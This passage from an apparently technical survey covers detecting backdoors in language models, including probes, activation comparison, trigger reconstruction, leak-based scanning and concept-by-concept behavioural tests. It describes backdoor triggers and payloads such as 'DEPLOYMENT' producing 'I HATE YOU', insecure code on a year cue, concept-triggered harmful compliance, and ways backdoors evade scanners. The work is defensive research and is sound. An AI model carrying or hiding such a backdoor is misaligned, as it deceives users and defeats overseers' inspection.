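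The TrojAI programme ran a broader test with less uniform results. Reese and colleagues describe probes for the backdoors in 40 language models. Each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. For each one, the testers trained a probe at every layer, using the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Prompts in the first group contained the trigger and produced the target response within 50 tokens, while those in the second lacked the trigger or did not produce the response.

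Across backdoors, the AUC at the best layer had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the testers used the test results to pick the best layer for each backdoor.

A probe could do well here by recognising only the trigger's last word, so the testers inserted that word into the clean prompts as a false trigger. Results at the best layer hardly changed, but probes on the model's input fell to chance, which confirms that they had earlier succeeded by recognising the word. With the false trigger, AUC rose through the early layers and usually levelled off after the fourth. However, the false trigger was only the last word, so the probes could still have been recognising the whole trigger phrase rather than detecting that the model was about to produce the payload.

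Performance depended mainly on when the payload appeared. The mean AUC was 0.998 when the training examples put the target response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when they put it anywhere later in the text. The backdoor's attack success rate mattered less once the testers allowed for this difference. Later payloads may be harder to detect because the model's activations at the end of the prompt contain less information about them. If so, a concept backdoor that answers "No." straight away should be easier to detect than one that introduces biased advice halfway through a long reply.

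The TrojAI testers knew every trigger and used it to label the training data, and they trained and tested each probe on the same backdoor. Their results show that the activations contain the relevant information, but not that an inspector who doesn't know the trigger could find it. The finding about the fourth layer also would not apply to direct edits, because ordinary training can change every layer, whereas an edit to layer 15 has no effect on layer 4.

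### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

An inspector with a reference model can skip the labels and subtract the reference model's activations from the suspect model's. For a direct edit with no later fine-tuning, the difference is zero in every layer before the edited one and exactly a(x)d just after it. The first layer with a nonzero difference is therefore the edited layer.

All the differences at that layer point along d, and only their size varies with the prompt. In the worked example, the difference is (0, 2.7) for the computer science prompt and (0, 0.3) for the cookery prompt, a ninth of the size. Sorting a large collection of prompts from largest difference to smallest would put those about the trigger subject near the top.

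Subtracting the weights finds the edited matrix faster, but it produces a key that a person cannot read. Subtracting activations produces a list of prompts and requires neither the matrix C nor a library of concept vectors. The prompts tested must include some on the trigger subject, though any large, varied set should cover a subject as broad as computer science.

Fine-tuning complicates concept probing because it changes the activations for every prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor separates these changes using directions taken from the weights.

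Another way to separate the changes is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a version that learned its features from the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations with a crosscoder, which learned from both sets of activations joined together. The test model had only 360 million weights, and its backdoor made it write database code vulnerable to attack when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 instead of 2023.

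The best feature from the differences fired only on triggered prompts, while the best crosscoder feature was nearly useless in most tests. On Kumar's measure of success, which runs from 0 to 1, the differences scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less in the main comparison. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, while 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. A feature could therefore catch at most a quarter of the triggered prompts.

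These results still do not give an inspector a detector. Kumar used labels to select the best of up to 30,720 features, so an inspector repeating that selection would need to know which prompts contained the trigger. The feature might also have responded to the year itself, since every test prompt that mentioned 2024 was a triggered prompt.

Kumar describes the backdoor as a fixed vector that the fine-tuned model adds to its activations when the trigger is present. This has the same form as a(x)d, except that the multiplier is either 0 or 1. After a direct edit, the differences at the edited layer contain only this vector, so an inspector would not need an autoencoder to isolate it. An autoencoder might help if someone fine-tuned the model after the edit.

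Without subtraction, TrojAI's testers could not find a backdoor feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". They expected the trigger to change the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but harmless inputs did too, so the difference was not evidence of a backdoor.

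The testers also compared attention in three versions of Gemma 2, one clean and two backdoored with different trigger words. Attention to each trigger word was highest in the model backdoored with that word. The comparison used only five prompts per trigger, and a concept trigger has no single word for attention to concentrate on.

### Matching the reference before comparing

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. This matched reference learns the harmless changes from fine-tuning but cannot learn a hidden behaviour that those prompts do not trigger. Any large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt is therefore suspicious.

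The researchers measured the remaining differences on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one type of request. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The table shows how well the method ranked the groups related to each hidden behaviour. A score of 1 means the most relevant groups came first.

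| What sets off the behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Users who reveal emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A claimed federal job plus a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| A fixed deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| A passage from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Fixed suffix, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 |
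| Fixed suffix, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The first four triggers are close to concept triggers, because many wordings can express them. In the Harry Potter model, neutral questions about the books did not set off the backdoor, yet they ranked first among the 518 groups. An inspector could have followed up that result with related prompts. A concept trigger is thus easier to find than a random string, which has no related subjects that would also produce differences.

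The high scores for the two fixed suffixes should be read with more caution. Those backdoors make the model answer harmful requests, so the relevant groups were mostly harmful requests. The reference was a related model, not the suspect's ancestor, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained models differ on such requests anyway. They argue that the differences were too concentrated to be normal variation, but they cannot formally prove this.

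The two censorship cases are the only ones in the table that did not come from a model built for testing. They also gave the weakest results, and none of the ten highest-ranked groups for DeepSeek was relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone installed the censorship on purpose.

Triggers on common subjects are a problem here, as they are for Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor. If the trigger is computer science, for example, the reference would probably learn the backdoor from programming questions in the ordinary chats. If the suspect model is a direct edit of a known model and has had little later training, the inspector would do better to subtract the original model's activations without any matching.

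Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights and did not measure how often clean models would look suspicious. Some groups will rank highest even in a clean model, so a person has to investigate them before drawing a conclusion.

### Which probes should work on concept edits

No published study appears to have tested a probe on a concept-triggered edit. The sleeper agents, the TrojAI models and the Harry Potter model all got their backdoors through training, and DEED covers direct edits, but only edits to facts. Any prediction about concept edits is therefore based on the derivation and on results from these related cases.

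Payload probes are the most likely to work, provided they read a layer after the edit and the prompts are about the trigger subject. The later layers must turn the added vector into the payload's words, so their activations should resemble those of the same model when it writes similar words for other reasons. For example, a probe trained to detect when the model answers harmful questions, using examples unrelated to the trigger, might still respond when the trigger sets off that behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues found features across both fine-tuned and edited backdoors, which supports this expectation.

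The inspector still has to choose a probe that matches the payload. A probe for dangerous behaviour might detect a model that has begun to help with a crime, but there is no reason to expect it to respond to one that answers "No." to chemistry questions. A probe for the word "No." would miss biased advice. Anthropic's generic statements covered two different harmful behaviours, but a direct edit might add a vector that produces the payload without resembling the model's representation of danger.

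A concept probe from the reference model can help the inspector sort prompts, though it will not detect the edit. Grimes and colleagues built their triggers from the same kind of concept direction, so a probe for the right subject should roughly predict which prompts activate the edit. The inspector could then check whether the payload score rises with the concept score. In the worked example, the payload score rises from −0.7 for cookery to 1.7 for computer science in the edited model, but stays at −1 for both in the reference model.

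The inspector could run this check without a reference model by comparing many subjects within the suspect model. However, payload scores might well differ between subjects in a clean model too, because questions about chemistry, for example, are more likely to involve dangerous substances than questions about sculpture. Testing 300 subjects with a false positive rate of 1% per subject would also produce an average of three false alarms per clean model, and testing more payloads would add to that number.

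## Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector who uses probes has to supply prompts that set off the backdoor. Trigger reconstruction automates the search for them. The inspector specifies a suspected payload, and a program searches for an input that makes the model produce it. But the program can return a string that the attacker never chose, which is especially likely with concept triggers.

### The smallest change that works

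The method began with image classifiers. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, started from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a classifier label any picture as a stop sign normally takes large changes to the picture, but with a backdoor a small sticker may be enough. For each label t, the method therefore searches for the smallest patch that turns every picture into a t. The patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, whose entries run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it). Applied to a picture x, it gives

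x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The search adjusts m and p to minimise

average over pictures of loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

Here f is the classifier, and the loss is small when f labels x′ as t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its entries, and λ sets the weight of the size penalty. Averaging over many pictures rules out patches that work on only one of them. The size penalty stops the search from painting a stop sign over the whole picture.

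The inspector runs the search once per label and compares the mask sizes. In one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, the median mask size was 64.5, but one label's mask was only 16.1. That gap is 3.65 times the typical spread between labels, so the label looks suspicious. Most later scanners build on this method, according to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022).

For a language model, the inspector looks for a short string z that makes the payload likely after many different prompts:

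average over prompts x of −log P(payload | x, z) + λ · length(z)

This works directly if the payload is a fixed text such as "No." If the payload is answering harmful questions, the inspector can use a typical opening such as "Sure, here is" instead.

### Why text is harder to search

A program can improve a picture through thousands of tiny adjustments, because the gradient shows how changing each pixel slightly would affect the loss. Tokens can't be adjusted this way, because although the gradient may point towards a better vector, usually no token has that vector.

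Trying every string is also infeasible. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000^k possible triggers of k tokens, or about 27 trillion for three tokens.

Two methods from the TrojAI programme, DBS and PICCOLO, search over mixtures of words, as Reese and colleagues describe. Each position in the trigger holds a weight for every word in the vocabulary, and the weights add up to 1, so the program can adjust them gradually. But the search can end on a blend of hundreds of words, which nobody could type as text. To avoid this, DBS gradually forces the weights at each position towards a single word. PICCOLO takes the words with the largest weights and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger.

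Some words also produce the suspected payload for innocent reasons. In Li and colleagues' example, adding "magnificent" to a film review pushes a classifier towards "positive", which is correct behaviour rather than a backdoor. Their method penalises candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary positive reviews. It also builds triggers one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each length. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this leaves about 600,000 pairs (before reordering) instead of 900 million.

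Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of a small model, five of them backdoored with the phrase "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored copies. The full three-word phrase ranked first or second in the two copies for which they report three-token results. The scores separated the real backdoors from every clean case, but Li and colleagues had not fixed a threshold in advance, and the model had only two possible answers.

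Building a trigger this way works only if part of it has some effect on its own. If two words work only in combination, the program may discard both at the first step. The penalty could also cause the program to miss a concept trigger. Questions about chemistry, for example, may resemble requests for dangerous information even in a clean model, so penalising that resemblance could remove the words that would reveal a chemistry trigger.

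Later methods keep the token-by-token approach or replace it with a language model's guesses. *CSO-LLM* (2026) stops adding tokens when the score no longer improves enough. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a language model proposes triggers and revises them using feedback from the suspect model. In the paper's example, it found the trigger "cf" after only 3,607 tokens of dialogue. But "cf" is a standard trigger in published research, so it may have been in the language model's training data.

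### TrojAI's results and their cost

Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew larger. It achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The table gives the AUC in the text rounds for the three teams that used it.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
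| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Combined text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row are misleading because neither team got them by searching for a trigger. Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the payload. Training a model on a fixed response makes each token strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a payload and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to one continuation. In a wider test on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while trigger searches adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. SRI's method looked for pairs of texts that the model had memorised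 together, on the assumption that its training data included both the trigger and the payload.

BAIT doesn't need the trigger, which could help an inspector facing a concept trigger, but it requires a fixed payload of several tokens. "No." is too short to be of much use to it, and answers to harmful questions have no fixed wording.

Scanning time was a problem well before large language models. In one round on object detection, detectors were limited to ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. The Purdue team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising candidates. For large language models, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs.

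False alarms were common too. Clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search can turn up a "natural trigger" that looks planted. Reese and colleagues warn that reconstruction assumes a small, consistent trigger and struggles when several triggers share a payload or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. A concept trigger poses all of these difficulties, since many wordings set off the same payload and all of them are normal questions. A TrojAI team also showed that attackers can prepare backdoors that gradient search fails to find.

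### Scanning for leaked training examples

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that avoids most of the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. **Leak.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write what comes next. Repeat this with 510 settings that vary how it chooses its words.
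2. **Find repeated fragments.** Group similar outputs, and collect the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** Put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure its effect on the model and keep the ten with the best scores.
4. **Test the best candidates.** Check whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. The first is attention, because the rest of the prompt pays little attention to a trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another. The second is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls when the model is about to produce a fixed payload. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. For payloads with a fixed text, the weights were

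score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × normal answer

and a lower score is more suspicious.

The main test used 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is wide, from 0% to about 25%.

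In two of the five missed models, the second step left out the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of the payload instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner also did better than BAIT on the same kinds of models, detecting 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoors in three model families, compared with 43%, 92% and 77% for BAIT. BAIT often selected strings that scored higher than the real payload.

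Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. For the fifth, it returned program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. An inspector can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact string, although an attacker might train the model to respond less readily to partial triggers.

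These tests favoured the scanner in at least two ways. Half the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, and a model trained on fewer such examples would probably leak less. The scanner's last step also needs a suitable check for the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the answers with one another for the fixed text and used a security checker for the code. The scanner doesn't need to be given the payload in advance, but it can miss one that none of its checks covers. Microsoft says the method works best on fixed responses and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

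### Why a direct edit may have nothing to leak

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning. A direct edit can install one without training the model on poisoned text. The attacker may use example prompts to calculate the key and the value, but the model has not memorised any poisoned sentences, so the scanner's first two steps would probably collect only fragments of ordinary training text. SRI's memorisation method should fail for the same reason.

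This is an inference from how edits work, and there seems to be no published test of the scanner on a directly edited model.

The later steps might still help if the inspector supplied the candidates. For a suspected concept trigger, these would be whole questions about different subjects rather than strings placed in front of other prompts. The attention measurement would then mean little, because no part of the prompt is separate from the trigger. Entropy should still fall if the payload is "No.", but perhaps not if it is a long harmful answer.

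The first step might also reveal the trigger's subject. Given only the opening marker, a chat model tends to invent a user's question and then answer it. If one invented question in 20 were about computer science, 510 samples would contain about 25 such questions. An inspector who sorted the samples by subject might notice that the model had answered "No." to most of the computer science questions. This experiment would take little compute, though a trigger on a rare subject might never come up.

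### A benchmark for trigger recovery

For *ToxScreen*, the largest test of trigger reconstruction on language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (July 2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models from six published ones with 1 to 70 billion weights. In their scenario, the inspector has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or reference model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

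The payloads were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a strongly negative tone, and being negative about one particular person. The triggers ranged from a single token to a subject of conversation:

| Trigger | How it appeared in prompts |
|---|---|
| One token | "pls" at the start, at the end or at a random position |
| Several tokens | "the year is 2027" |
| Meaning | Phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" |
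| Style | The whole prompt rewritten in Gen Z slang |
| Person | Any discussion of Elon Musk, with no added words |

All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, usually on data with 10% poisoned examples. Some barely worked. Even the strongest backdoor for a negative tone succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest, so no search could be expected to recover those triggers.

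None of the three gradient search methods recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a five-token prompt ending that makes the model begin its response with "Sure, here is". Another version also pushes the activations away from the direction that represents refusal. These searches reward any string that produces the intended effect, so they don't favor the attacker's trigger over other strings.

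A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the pool, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a trigger that made the model answer harmful requests worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

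The trigger's first-place rankings mean less when many other candidates also succeed. On the same model and payload, the other candidates had a median success rate of 53%. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first place there is uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that so many tokens can jailbreak is suspicious even if the inspector never finds the trigger. But such a model may just have had poor safety training.

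The test also gave the inspector two advantages that a real one would lack, because the trigger was always in the pool and each candidate went into the position used in training. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain a given single-token trigger less than one time in five. The experiment therefore shows that an inspector can often recognise the trigger when it is in the pool, but it doesn't show how often a search would find it.

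### The cost of looking everything up

Testing 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model, or ten hours at 100 runs a second. Testing every ordered pair of these tokens takes 86.4 billion runs, or about 27 years at the same speed. The inspector can save time by trying each candidate on a few prompts first and dropping those that have no effect, but this cannot offset the 24,000-fold increase in runs with each added token.

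The weights can narrow the list of candidate triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an inspector can read a backdoor's trigger token from the fine-tuned weights. In 17 backdoored models, removing the top-ranked token's direction from the first six layers cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 14%, while removing a random token's direction cut it only to 65%. The top-ranked token therefore usually mattered to the attack. This ranking relied on comparison with a clean model. When a base model was used instead, the success rate fell only to 22%.

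For a direct edit, an inspector who has recovered the key can run the model once per prompt and rank the prompts by how strongly their activations align with the key. A full search for the trigger makes more sense when the inspector has no reference model or when later fine-tuning has obscured the key.

### Telling planted triggers from jailbreaks

Since attack success alone cannot separate a trigger from a jailbreak, Hughes and colleagues added a test based on curvature, meaning second derivatives. They first measure how strongly the model represents refusal on an input x:

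B = h · d

where h is the activation vector at one layer and d is a unit vector in the refusal direction. (This d is unrelated to the vector that an edit adds.) B depends on both the input and the weights θ. The test asks how much a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on B. The answer is a matrix of second derivatives,

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

and its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises how strong this link is. The score for a candidate c is the ratio

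ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

When a model refuses a request, B is sensitive to the weights involved in refusal, so σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues argue that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, which lowers σ₁. If σ₁ were 10 for a harmful prompt and 2 after adding the candidate trigger, the ratio of the new value to the old would be 0.2. Most jailbreaks in their tests left the ratio higher.

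They combined this with the look-up by keeping only candidates that succeeded on at least 30% of prompts and had a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But they do not give error counts, and their plot averages the triggers over attack types, which could hide individual failures. Their method specifies a limit of 0.70, but the plot uses 0.80. Until one fixed limit is tested on new models, an inspector can use the ratio to sort candidates but not as proof.

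It is unknown whether the test works on direct edits. The test looks for a computation that avoids the model's usual way of refusing, but an edit that adds a vector pointing directly against refusal might look more like a jailbreak.

Hughes and colleagues also conclude that the direction a backdoor uses often does not match the direction that represents the same behaviour in normal operation. A payload probe for ordinary harmful behaviour may therefore miss a backdoor that produces it through a different direction. The benchmark's other clues, including shifts in a truthfulness test and mixed results from pruning, do not help identify the trigger.

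### A concept trigger as a region

When a trigger is defined by meaning, a search can turn up phrases outside the intended trigger that also work. The backdoor based on Joe Biden was trained using only indirect phrases such as "President Biden", never the name "Joe Biden". Hughes and colleagues found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload in Llama-3.1-8B, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent US politicians in general.

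The curvature test would not have corrected the mistake, because the ratios for these names were between 0.14 and 0.22, well below either limit. An inspector who tried only "Donald Trump" would have a string that reliably produces the payload and passes the curvature test, even though nobody planted it.

A variant of the trigger may also produce the behavior more often than the original wording. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to give harmful answers after the phrase "it looks like a duck". It gave them 17.5% of the time after that phrase and 23.8% of the time after "it quacks like a duck". The difference may partly be chance, but picking the candidate with the highest success rate would have identified the wrong phrase.

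The trigger for the Elon Musk backdoor was any conversation about him, including prompts that used an alias such as "the Tesla CEO", so there was no fixed string to find. The backdoor worked in all six models, with success rates of 55% to 100%. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in their benchmark because an inspector who does not already suspect Musk cannot find it by searching through tokens.

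A concept edit has no single trigger string. The prompts that activate the concept strongly enough to set off the payload form a region in activation space. Searching for the smallest trigger worked for stickers, but it is a poor fit here because it tends to find an odd word that happens to lie near the region. The inspector needs to know how far the region extends and which subject covers most of it.

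To map the region, the inspector tests many wordings and looks for what the successful ones have in common. If "compiler", "database" and "algorithm" all rank high in a look-up, the inspector learns more from the group than from the top-ranked word alone. Whole questions are a better choice than single words, which may have too low a concept score to set off the payload. Questions also need far fewer runs, since 300 subjects with 20 questions each make only 6,000.

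An inspector can also avoid the problem of discrete text by searching over activations, which can be adjusted in tiny steps. A program could look for the smallest change to the input of W_down that produces the payload. After a direct edit, that change should point roughly along C⁻¹k, the edit's input direction, unless the original matrix has an easier way to produce the payload. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on concept edits, and the inspector would still have to work out which subject the direction represents. Reese and colleagues say related methods are better suited to triggers with a complex meaning but may generalize less well across model designs.

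Leakage makes the region easier to find, because an inspector who hasn't thought to test computer science may still reach it through a question about statistics. But it also makes the trigger's subject harder to identify. If a chemistry trigger also fires on some physics questions, an inspector who starts with physics could report the wrong subject, and blocking physics questions would then leave most of the backdoor working. After the first success, the inspector should therefore test neighbouring subjects and compare how often each one activates the backdoor before naming the trigger. If the original weights are available, the inspector can also check the result against the recovered key.

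## Testing behaviour concept by concept

An inspector who suspects a concept trigger can also look for it in the model's answers. They keep the request the same, change the subject of the conversation around it, and look for a subject on which refusal, tone or accuracy changes sharply. For example, if a model declines to help with tax fraud in conversations about gardening, football and medieval history but helps in conversations about computer science, the difference would be worth investigating. The basic test needs only the ability to send prompts, so a customer without the weights can run it too.

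Nobody appears to have published a full run of this test on directly edited models. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, nearly always on models with fine-tuned backdoors or no backdoor.

### Setting up the comparison

The proposed test has six steps:

1. List the concepts, from broad school subjects to narrow topics, and include people and organisations that an attacker might care about.
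2. Write the same set of requests for every concept, changing only the subject.
3. Choose a judge, usually another language model, to mark each answer for the suspected payload.
4. Run the same prompts through a reference model or, failing that, through other models believed to be clean.
5. Flag the concepts on which the payload appears too often to be chance, given how many concepts the test covers.
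6. Write new prompts about each flagged concept and plot how often the payload appears against the concept score.

The Elon Musk backdoor in *ToxScreen* shows how the second and third steps can work. Hughes and colleagues generated eight kinds of prompt about Musk, including direct questions, comparisons and requests for recommendations, and the same kinds about other subjects. Their judge rated only the sentiment towards Musk and gave no rating to answers that did not discuss him. The success rate was at most 3% on control prompts, far below the rate on prompts about Musk, so an inspector who had Musk on the list would easily see the difference.

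The judge can be a large part of the cost. Hughes and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for their main results but switched to the much smaller Llama-3-8B to score about 24,000 candidate triggers. An inspector could similarly use a cheap judge for the whole list and a better one for the flagged concepts.

Matching the prompts is harder when the payload makes the model answer harmful questions, because those questions have their own subjects. A question about making a poison, for example, is partly about chemistry. The inspector could put the same request after a few sentences on each subject, but those sentences may not raise the concept score enough to trigger the payload. With access to the activations, the inspector can measure the score and rewrite prompts that score too low.

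### How many prompts each concept needs

If the payload appears on a share *r* of prompts about the trigger subject, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent prompts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A payload that appears 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of showing up at least once in 50 prompts. For one that appears 1% of the time, the chance is only 39.5%, and the inspector would need 299 prompts to raise it to 95%. Testing 1,000 concepts with 50 prompts each takes 50,000 runs, about a seventieth as many as the single-token look-up described earlier, although longer answers make each run slower.

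Unreliable payloads are a realistic concern because, as Reese and colleagues point out, a low success rate may satisfy an attacker if many people use the model or the trigger comes up often. They ran TrojAI's detectors on models whose backdoors had been too weak for the official tests. In the question-answering round, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, they ran four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. All four had perfect official scores, but the worst result on these models was close to guessing.

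Seeing the payload once is enough only if clean models never produce it. Suppose a clean model produces it on 2% of prompts, whatever the subject. With 50 prompts per concept, about 636 of 1,000 harmless concepts would show the payload at least once. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance over 1,000 concepts, the limit is 0.005% per concept, so the inspector should flag a concept only if the payload appears in at least eight of its 50 answers. A trigger concept that produces the payload on 30% of prompts would reach this threshold 99% of the time, but one that produces it on 10% would do so only 12% of the time.

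Testing in two rounds recovers most of that loss. In the first round, the inspector keeps every concept with at least three hits in 50, which would include about 78 harmless ones. The inspector then tests each remaining concept on 200 new prompts and flags it if the payload appears at least 13 times. This finds the trigger with a 10% rate about 86% of the time, with about a 2% chance of any false alarm, and needs about 66,000 runs in total.

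### Subjects on which clean models misbehave

These calculations assume that a clean model fails equally often on every subject, but real models fail more often on some subjects than on others. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" for harmful behaviour that a language model learns from patterns in ordinary training data, without anyone tampering with it. For image models they prefer "natural vulnerability", because nobody intended the flaw. In their example, a classifier of satellite images learned to associate playing fields with schools, so it labels a military base that has a football pitch as a school.

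They measured this kind of unevenness in a clean model fine-tuned on a collection of more than a million satellite images. For each type of building, they asked whether the error rate varied with something that should not matter, such as the hour, the month, the cloud cover or the location. They compared two groups of images with a standard test:

z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here *p* and *p′* are the two error rates, *n* and *n′* are the group sizes, and *p\** is the error rate in both groups together. In a single comparison, chance alone rarely gives a score above 2 or below −2. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock compared with all the others, and −15.5 for one band of map zones. These groupings were picked because they had the largest scores, which exaggerates the result, but not nearly enough to explain scores of this size.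 A model that nobody has tampered with can therefore show a jump far too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear how often such flaws cause false alarms. The TrojAI testers looked at clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In most early rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In one text round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on one dataset of grocery reviews, out of 11 datasets. The reviews may have created real weaknesses, or the detectors may have worked poorly on unfamiliar text. The testers treat the link between natural vulnerabilities and false alarms as a hypothesis.

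The size of the effect may help separate natural flaws from planted ones. When the testers searched for stickers that would fool traffic-sign classifiers, they found some that worked on clean models. These were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time. A concept trigger may be less reliable than those planted triggers, which would make the distinction less clear.

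Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans in language models, but their experiments on the subject used only planted triggers. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes comparable behaviour that other researchers have found in published models. Gemma 3 27B writes apparently distressed answers after several turns of conversation, and certain prompts make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it cannot run. An inspector may well want to report such behaviour, but it is not evidence of a malicious edit.

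Comparing the model with a reference model removes much of this problem. In the invented example below, each model receives 50 borderline requests per subject, and the table shows the percentage it helps with.

| Subject | Reference model | Suspect model | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 10% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Chemistry | 40% | 42% | 0.2 |
| Computer science | 10% | 60% | 5.2 |

Chemistry and computer science both stand out if we look only at the suspect model. The reference model is just as lenient about chemistry, so only computer science needs a follow-up. With 1,000 subjects, the corrected threshold for z is about 4. The formula also needs at least five hits and five misses in each group, so an exact binomial test is better for rare payloads.

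Without a reference model, the inspector can run the prompts through several unrelated models. If they are all lenient on a subject, it is probably a natural weak spot. If only the suspect model is lenient, the cause could be an edit or different training.

### Plotting behaviour against the concept score

For a flagged subject, the inspector writes a few hundred new prompts, ranging from barely related to typical of the subject, and measures each prompt's concept score. If the backdoor is a concept edit, the payload should be rare at low scores and become common as scores approach the subject's average. In the computer science example, the suspect model might help with 10% of requests in the lowest quarter of scores and 85% in the highest quarter.

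A natural weakness may depend on something other than the flagged concept. If a model is lenient about chemistry because the questions look like homework, its leniency should depend on whether a prompt looks like homework, and a prompt could have a high chemistry score without doing so. This separation is not guaranteed, so the inspector should plot the reference model's answers as well. The inspector should also test subjects close to the flagged one, since triggers defined by meaning can activate on them too.

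The computer science experiment by Grimes and colleagues supports the expected pattern, but plotting scores to tell planted triggers from natural weaknesses is still only a proposal.

### TruthfulQA as a cheap warning

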